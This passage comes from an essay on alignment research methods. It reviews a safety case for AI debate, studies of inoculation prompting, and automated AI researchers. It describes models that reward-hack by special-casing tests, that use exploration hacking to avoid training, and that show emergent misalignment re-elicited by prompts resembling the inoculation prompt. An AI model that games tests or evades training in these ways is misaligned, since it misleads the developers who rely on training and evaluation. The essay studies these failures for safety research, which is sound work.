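For each claim, Buhl and colleagues list the supporting evidence and the "defeaters", facts that would undermine it. One threat to the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. They call the assumption that this is the main threat mostly a hunch, and they leave the evidence boxes for this assumption and for stability blank. One defeater for the second claim is that a debater could use the same word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim would not notice.

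The experiments that Buhl and colleagues review test much less than this. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, for instance when only the debaters could read the text. The benefit has not carried over to set-ups where debaters and judges have similar information. Most experiments used one dataset of reading questions and simple protocols that did little to break questions into subclaims. These results support the idea that debate can pass on information, but they leave open whether it helps a judge with an argument that is too hard to follow, as the rationale predicts.

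Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment researchers for mostly using safety cases to justify finished systems, whereas engineers in aviation and other safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Even so, the sketch answers part of the sceptical argument, because it breaks "debate is safe because of a theorem" into claims that researchers can challenge one at a time and marks the ones that have no evidence.

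### Inoculation prompting

Debate's most important assumptions concern systems more capable than their judges. The rationale for inoculation prompting is much easier to test, because researchers can change the training prompt and observe the effect.

A model trained on programming solutions that cheat by handling only the test case shown in the problem learns to cheat too. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to each training prompt asking for code that works only on the given test case, then removed the instruction after training. The resulting model cheated less and wrote more correct solutions than one trained without the instruction.

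Inoculation prompting is meant to work because an instruction to cheat already makes cheating likely, so training has less to change. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls this "explaining away". Suppose fitting the flawed data requires cheating 90 percent of the time, and the model initially cheats 1 percent of the time under the ordinary prompt and 80 percent under the inoculation prompt. Training must then raise the log-probability of cheating by $\ln(0.9/0.01)=4.5$ under the ordinary prompt but only by $\ln(0.9/0.8)=0.12$ under the inoculation prompt.

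This predicts that unrelated prompts should not work. Wichers and colleagues tried four, such as an instruction not to write in C#, and these prompts worked much less well. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code with two nearly identical system prompts. The prompt about a coding assistant whose code often has subtle errors reduced emergent misalignment, but the version that did not mention errors had no such effect.

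Prompts that produce more of the bad behaviour before training should also protect better against it when used in training. In four of the settings that Wichers and colleagues tested, the correlation between these two effects was between 0.57 and 0.90. A fifth setting is harder to explain, because none of the prompts made the Qwen 2 base model cheat before training, yet using them in training still reduced cheating. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model had not learned to follow instructions. That would explain why it didn't cheat when asked, but not why the prompts reduced cheating. The model may have learned to follow instructions early in training, which could be tested by measuring how often it cheats on request at several points during training.

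Tan and colleagues also derived a new prediction. They taught a small Qwen model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish text in capitals. If a prompt works through what it evokes, training with "You are Bob" should keep the model from learning to write in Spanish by default, even without mentioning Spanish. It did, about as well as an explicit instruction. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, so the results only partly supported the prediction.

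Some of the researchers originally expected the prompt to work for a different reason. They thought it would make the bad behaviour obedient, so the model would not learn to defy its instructions. One member of the project wrote in the discussion below the papers' announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, that the method probably does not work this way. A later experiment supports that doubt. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted behaviour, which they attached during training and removed afterwards. The adapter gave the model no permission to misbehave, but training with it still suppressed the unwanted behaviour. The adapter also worked for a cipher that the model could not write on request, where prompting failed.

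A rival explanation accounts for part of the effect of inoculation prompting. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with any fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, can tie what the model learns to that prompt. The unwanted behaviour then fades when the prompt is absent, but the skills the developer wanted to teach can fade too. Wichers and colleagues' results with unrelated prompts suggest that this isn't the whole effect, but every study of inoculation needs to include such prompts as a control.

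Inoculation prompting has a fairly well-tested explanation, but that doesn't guarantee the method will work. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models passed the standard tests for emergent misalignment but could misbehave when a system prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it meant the opposite. Tan and colleagues had seen the same thing with the system prompt "You write secure code". According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that bring the behaviour back most strongly put the model in internal states similar to those it had during inoculated training, though the evidence is only correlational. Training on the model's own outputs reduced the problem in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments but did not remove it.

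Developers may still want to use the method. Riché and colleagues cite a report that the method reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 percent in production reinforcement learning. But developers who use it should test their models with prompts that resemble the training prompts. The rationale for the method is itself a reason to run this check.

### Methods that AI researchers find

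DiscoPOP came from a search over loss functions, and AI systems can now search over whole training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten measurable problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods greatly reduced these problems and also worked on a benchmark that the search had not used, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

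The agents' methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had only one attempt to propose a method. But starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. For failures that a benchmark measures well, repeated testing seems more useful than an expert's reasons for expecting a method to work.

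A method found this way may have no rationale, and then tests are the only evidence for it. Testing on the held-out benchmark and on the larger models is valuable for this reason, but these tests cover only failures that someone knew how to measure.

When researchers can't quickly measure whether an idea works, they have to judge in advance which ideas are worth pursuing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tested this kind of judgment by comparing proposals from six language models with 2026 papers by human researchers in four areas. The models could use the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which ideas came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest below the human papers on expected chance of success, and proposals whose ideas matched no human paper did worst.

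Automated research may therefore be weakest where safety arguments most need help. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI systems could produce a convincing safety assessment with errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. A derivation that an AI agent writes after a successful search would need particular care, because the agent could produce many plausible rationales that the result supports about equally.

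### What a paper should report

A paper can introduce a useful method without testing its rationale, as long as it presents the rationale as motivation. If it claims that the rationale explains the results, readers need more than a table of scores:

- **The order of events.** Say whether the explanation came before or after the result, and how many other explanations or versions of the loss the researchers tried.
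- **The mediator.** Name the quantity through which the method should act, and report it for the new method and the baseline. For inoculation prompting, this would include how often the model misbehaves on request during training as well as before it.
- **A result that would count against the rationale.** State it before running the experiment, together with what the main rival explanation predicts. Tan and colleagues' test with Alice and Bob was informative because it could have failed, and half of it nearly did.
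- **A control without the rationale.** Give it the same data and tuning, and run both methods often enough to detect the difference that the paper claims. Examples are an unrelated prompt for inoculation or random rewards for reinforcement learning.
- **A check of the code.** Compare the gradient that the program computes with the one in the derivation, on a problem small enough to solve by hand. The two-response example was enough to expose a KL penalty that pushes in the wrong direction.

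A paper that claims a guarantee should instead put realistic numbers into the theorem, give evidence for each assumption in the setting where people will use the system, and describe what happens if an assumption is slightly false. Where no evidence exists, the paper should leave the space for it blank, as Buhl and colleagues did.
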